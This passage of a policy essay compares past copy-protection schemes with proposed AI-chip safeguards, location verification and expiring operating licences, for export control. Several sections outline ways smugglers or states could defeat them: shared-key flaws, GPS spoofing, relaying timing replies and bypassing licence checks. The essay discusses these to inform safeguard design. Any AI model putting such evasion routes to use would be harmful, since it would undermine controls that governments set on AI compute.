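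### Narrow scope and makers' consent

Congress passed copy-protection mandates for a few kinds of recorder, but the bills that covered computers failed. AI chips are a much narrower class than recorders were. According to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end data-centre AI chips. A mandate for them could therefore leave almost all electronics unaffected.

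A narrow definition can also leave out machines that people then use instead. The 1992 Act exempted personal computers, and people soon did most of their music copying on them. AI work could similarly move to gaming chips, which some buyers already use to avoid export controls. This suggests that Commerce should be able to revise the definition as chips improve. The parallel is imperfect, because a computer copied music at least as well as a digital tape recorder did, but gaming chips mostly lack the fast connections between chips that the largest training runs need.

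Rohlf argued more broadly that unless every sufficiently powerful chip has the mechanism, an adversary will buy one that doesn't. American law reaches further with AI chips than it did with recorders. The most advanced AI chips all depend on American technology somewhere in their production, as Vipra explained, so the US government can impose conditions on factories in other countries, but not on a supply chain that China builds for itself.

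Consent is harder to judge. The manufacturers had agreed to the 1992 mandate and, by Macrovision's account, to the 1998 one. The chipmakers' trade association opposed the Chip Security Act, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that another controversy would probably help the chip bills.

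National security may overcome objections that copyright could not. Senator Hollings had no foreign rival to point to. But Nvidia may also have objected less than its trade association did. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company's private assurances to Representative Foster went further than anything it had said in public. Nvidia has since made tracking a condition of some sales.

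The bill may also require very little. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic certifications from an American-headquartered company that kept continuous control of its chips. A large cloud company could probably meet that condition with the inventory it already keeps. So even if the bill passes, its passage will be weak evidence that Congress would impose a much more demanding safeguard over the industry's objections.

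### Authority and the approval of technologies

A court struck down the FCC's broadcast flag rule in 2005 because no statute gave the agency power over what a television did after receiving a programme. Congress could reduce that risk for AI chips by granting express authority, as the Chip Security Act would do for Commerce's tracking of exported chips. The Act would not clearly authorise limits on what a chip may compute, or rules for chips that never leave the United States. If Commerce used it for either purpose, opponents could argue that the department had exceeded its authority, much as librarians argued against the FCC. That argument might fail, because courts tend to defer to the government more on national security than on television, but clear wording in the statute would avoid the risk.

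A regulator with clear authority can still run a bad approval process. The studios got three companies to accept limits on distance partly because the FCC could weigh any factor it chose. Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, criticised the May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act for its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms. The Act's phrase "feasible and appropriate" could fit almost any method, so Commerce would have discretion similar to the FCC's, and companies would have good reason to lobby over it.

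Nvidia might want a standard modelled on Fleet Intelligence, which its competitors would then have to imitate. Start-ups that sell tracking systems might want a standard that Fleet Intelligence would fail. CDT recommended a single functional test for the broadcast flag, and Commerce could use one for chips by approving any method that shows, within a stated error rate, that a chip is not in a prohibited country. CDT also wanted an independent board that included manufacturers and consumer groups to review the broadcast flag system at least once a year and recommend ending it if necessary.

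This remedy depends on a public record, which may not exist for chips. CDT could trace the studios' wording in other companies' applications because the FCC's process was open. Commerce handles export licensing largely in confidence, and publishing the checks in detail could help smugglers evade them. Commerce could still publish the test and the reasons for each approval while keeping some detection methods secret.

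### Keys that fail one at a time

HDCP and DVD encryption relied on secrets that many devices shared, so one leak could expose many devices. A chip safeguard should not depend on any secret whose leak would defeat it on every chip. Rohlf has argued for this, saying that an attacker's costs should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

Unlocking many chips can cost far less if they share a flaw than if each has to be broken separately. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million to find a flaw that all chips of one model share, and can then exploit it for almost nothing. Unlocking 100,000 chips would cost about $5 million, or $50 each. If the laboratory had to extract a different key from every chip, at $10,000 each, the total would be $1 billion. Rohlf suggested deriving each key from tiny physical differences between chips, so that an attacker would need to repeat the work on each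 one.

Even if each chip has its own key, chips of the same model usually run the same firmware, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to bypass the safeguard on all of them without extracting a key. Manufacturers therefore need a way to replace the firmware quickly. Under CNAS's design, a security module would stop a chip from running without up-to-date firmware, so owners would have to install fixes. That would take much less time than the three months it took to get replacement keys onto new HD DVD and Blu-ray discs.

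Rohlf doubted that updates would be so simple when an adversary has the chip. An owner who has found a useful flaw will try to avoid the update that fixes it. CNAS's module prevents this only while it still works, and an attacker would look first for a flaw that disables it.

Some flaws are in the circuits themselves, so updates can't fix them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why these may be common. The same chip would do the work and verify it, so tighter security could mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which conflicts with commercial incentives. According to the paper, without a major effort, possibly including replacing millions of chips, such verification mechanisms "will likely have irreparable design flaws". One hardware expert said that whenever security researchers got hold of a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, they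 broke it. That is one person's impression, and a laboratory break may be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. But the concern about incentives has support from HDCP, for which Intel chose a weak design partly to save circuits. Rohlf noted that security circuits on an AI chip take up space that could hold more processor cores.

Hardware already in use should be less of an obstacle for AI chips than it was for HDCP, whose broken version is still in use because old televisions need it. Data centres replace their equipment faster than households replace televisions. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that major data centres would need perhaps three to five years to replace their computing capacity. Firmware updates could add safeguards to existing chips sooner, but with weaker security.

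### Settling early who may override it

Computer companies designed the TPM for business security, and game publishers later used it to identify banned players. Any general mechanism in an AI chip will probably be put to new uses too. Before installing one, governments and manufacturers should therefore decide who may change or override it.

Reuse is already part of the proposals for AI chips. CNAS recommends mandating the security features before all of them are needed, so that governments can respond quickly to new threats. It cites TPMs, which are already used against cheating in games, as one example of similar features. O'Gara and colleagues describe geolocking, which would disable a chip in a prohibited place, as a possible addition to location checks. Vipra considers this flexibility dangerous and compares it to facial recognition that police adopt to find missing children and then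 use for mass surveillance.

The TPM may be a misleading guide to how fast this could happen with AI chips. Game companies had to wait about twenty years until enough players had the TPM. A government that controlled the rules on every exported AI chip could change them with one update. But AI chip buyers are often large companies that can negotiate before they order, unlike buyers of home computers.

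Seth Schoen's owner override would let a smuggler make a chip give false reports, so it wouldn't work for AI chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, proposed requiring joint signatures for rule changes, but these control only the functions everyone knows about. Vipra objected that other countries could not be sure the United States had not built in a secret back door or made unmonitored chips for itself. To answer that objection, buyers would need to inspect both the design and samples of the finished chips.

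### What buyers would lose

Sony BMG's hidden software damaged customers' computers, and the company lost more trust than it would have by openly limiting copying. For AI chips, this suggests telling buyers exactly what the mechanism does, letting outsiders examine it and making sure it doesn't create new security holes. Shao called the Chip Security Act's attention to cybersecurity "cursory". The act's May 2025 text directed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" when requiring stronger mechanisms, which is much vaguer than a duty to test them for flaws.

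Record buyers could refuse a protected CD and find the music elsewhere. Companies that want the most powerful chips have fewer alternatives, so they may accept restrictions that would have ruined a consumer product. Nvidia has this advantage only while its chips are ahead. Vipra argued that controls would push other countries to develop their own chips, and noted that China, India and the EU were already supporting RISC-V, an open standard that designers can use without depending on Arm or Intel. That argument applies to export controls in general, so it is hard to say how much a location check would add to other countries' incentive to develop their own chips.

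Buyers may welcome a mechanism that also protects them. Many businesses wanted TPMs for disk encryption, which kept thieves from reading the data on stolen laptops. AI companies fear that their models will be stolen, and hardware that reveals tampering could help. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* puts the chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030 at about 50%, but at only about 15% if governments do nothing to require it. Its author reasons that manufacturers would already have invested more if customer demand were strong, but calls the estimates largely intuitive.

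A mechanism that keeps thieves out also won't necessarily stop the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that the users of a monitored chip could themselves be the attackers, which was true of DVD players too.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Someone who copies a film can put it online for everyone, but altering an AI chip gives its owner the use of only that chip. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies typically used more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s to train the most advanced systems. If manufacturers exported a million chips and the safeguard failed on 1% of them, smugglers would have 10,000 working chips, less than a tenth of what companies used to train such a system. Copy protection with the same failure rate would not have stopped a film from spreading.

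This is the best reason to expect more from chip safeguards than from copy protection. It no longer holds if all the chips share a flaw, or once somebody has trained a model, because the model is a file that people can copy like a film. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it.

The supply of AI chips is also easier to control. More than 300 companies signed the DVD licence, whereas Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. CNAS concluded in January 2024 that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate to put a mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. This will be less true if China's manufacturers catch up.

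Nobody could have inspected DVD players in people's living rooms, so the players themselves had to resist tampering. AI chips sit in data centres, where inspectors can look at them. CNAS suggests that these chips could at first just be tamper-evident, meaning that opening one would leave a permanent mark for an inspector to find. This is much easier than making a chip tamper-proof, but it works only where the owner lets inspectors in, and a rival government might refuse.

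That government might also be the attacker. HDCP's robustness rules covered attacks made with soldering irons and affordable specialist tools. Rohlf expects a state to buy large numbers of chips for physical attacks, extract their firmware and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. In its review of similar technology, CNAS had mentioned the iPhone's secure processor, which had largely withstood attacks. Rohlf thought that comparison was misleading because an adversary would spend far more on evading export controls than anyone had spent on unlocking iPhones. The same objection applies to copy protection. Hobbyists and small companies did most to defeat it, so its record probably understates the risk a state poses to chip safeguards.

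The biggest difference between copy protection and AI-chip safeguards is in the consequences of failure. A studio or game company can profit from protection that lasts a few weeks. Export controls meant to slow a rival down can also succeed without stopping it. But if the purpose is to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, one evasion may defeat it. The *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* memo argues that punishing a violation afterwards may then be pointless, so no player should have any technical way to break the rules. The DVD negotiators' aim of "keeping honest people honest" would fall far short of that.

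Not everyone accepts that the stakes are so high. Rohlf is sceptical that models become more dangerous as they grow, and Vipra rejects the idea that national security should come before other concerns. Both give more weight to the burdens on owners and competitors. Readers who agree with them should probably be satisfied with much weaker protection, or with none.

### Applying the cases to location verification

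Manufacturers would have to do little to support location verification, since existing chips can sign timed replies with updated software. Companies would also benefit if the checks let them sell to countries that the US government would otherwise restrict. Like the mandates of 1992 and 1998, location verification is a narrow request that relies on settled technology, and Nvidia has already accepted part of it.

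The method of locating a chip matters, though, and Shao distinguishes three. A chip can calculate its position from outside signals such as GPS and report it, an observer can infer the position from the structure of the network, or a server can time the chip's replies. Shao argues that all three could do more harm than good under the Act's wording. The worry is easiest to understand with GPS, because an owner could feed the chip false signals, while timing is harder to cheat.

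A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could still have a computer near the server answer in the chip's place. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to extract each key separately, but a shared flaw that let people copy keys out through software would make this easy. Key storage is where location verification is most at risk of repeating the mistakes of HDCP and DVD encryption, so Commerce should want evidence of how the keys are stored before it approves a system.

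False alarms are a more ordinary problem. If a million chips take the test every day and network delays make one in 10,000 fail, Commerce or the manufacturer would have to investigate 100 false alarms a day. The MPAA's old method of counting only the fastest of several replies would reduce that number. Data centres without an outside connection would still need inspections.

Renting chips abroad is a gap much like the analogue output on a DVD player, and only rules for cloud companies can close it. Both that gap and the lack of any limit on what chips compute matter less if the aim is to make large-scale smuggling slow, expensive and easier to notice.

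Buyers would probably tolerate it, because even a chip that fails the test keeps working. They would have more reason to object if governments later added geolocking. Stating in the statute that geolocking would need a new act of Congress would address the TPM problem better than a promise from Nvidia.

### Applying the cases to renewable operating licences

An operating licence is much stronger against an ordinary smuggler, because the stolen chip stops working even if no inspector finds it. CNAS suggested that an early version could be delivered through a firmware update for chips that companies already planned to export to places with a high risk of smuggling. In return, manufacturers would get permission for those exports.

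Getting manufacturers to accept expiring licences would be harder than getting them to accept location verification, because they would have to tell customers that an expensive product could stop working if somebody else declined to renew its licence. The closest precedent among consumer products is Divx, whose discs stopped working permanently after the company closed the service. Companies that buy AI chips are more used to expiring licences than film buyers were, since much of their software has them. They would still want to know what happens if the licensing body closes, makes a mistake or comes under political pressure.

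A longer licence protects honest owners better against an outage at the licensing body, but it also gives smugglers more time. With an allowance of 1,000 hours, a smuggled chip could run continuously for up to about 42 days. If operators renewed only at the last moment, on dates spread evenly over that period, an outage would stop about 2.4% of the chips each day. If they renewed with 21 days left, no chip would stop in the first 21 days of an outage.

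HDCP's history shows the danger of relying on a single secret like the licensing body's signing key. No chip would contain the signing key, though, so nobody could recover it by taking chips apart, whereas attackers could recover HDCP's table that way. Several organisations could each hold a part of the key, so that no single thief or government could issue licences. The chips would also need a secure way to accept a new public key if the signing key leaked. Designers have to build that in from the start, because they can't count on getting smuggled chips back to add it later.

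A flaw that made chips skip the licence check would be even harder to repair, since owners who used it would no longer need renewals or updates. The licensing body might notice that a chip's renewals had stopped, but the chip could also be broken or in storage. Inspectors could check in countries that admitted them. In China, where American officials most want the limit to hold, the chip would have to withstand attacks by a state laboratory without inspections as a backup. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Until then, licences would work best in friendly countries and against smugglers with limited resources.

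A narrower licence would reduce buyers' objections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes an option to require a current licence only for computations above a certain size. Universities and ordinary businesses could then use their chips without permission, even during an outage at the licensing body. But the chip would have to detect a large computation split into many small ones, and according to the paper, early versions may have to compromise on both security and the sophistication of the rules.
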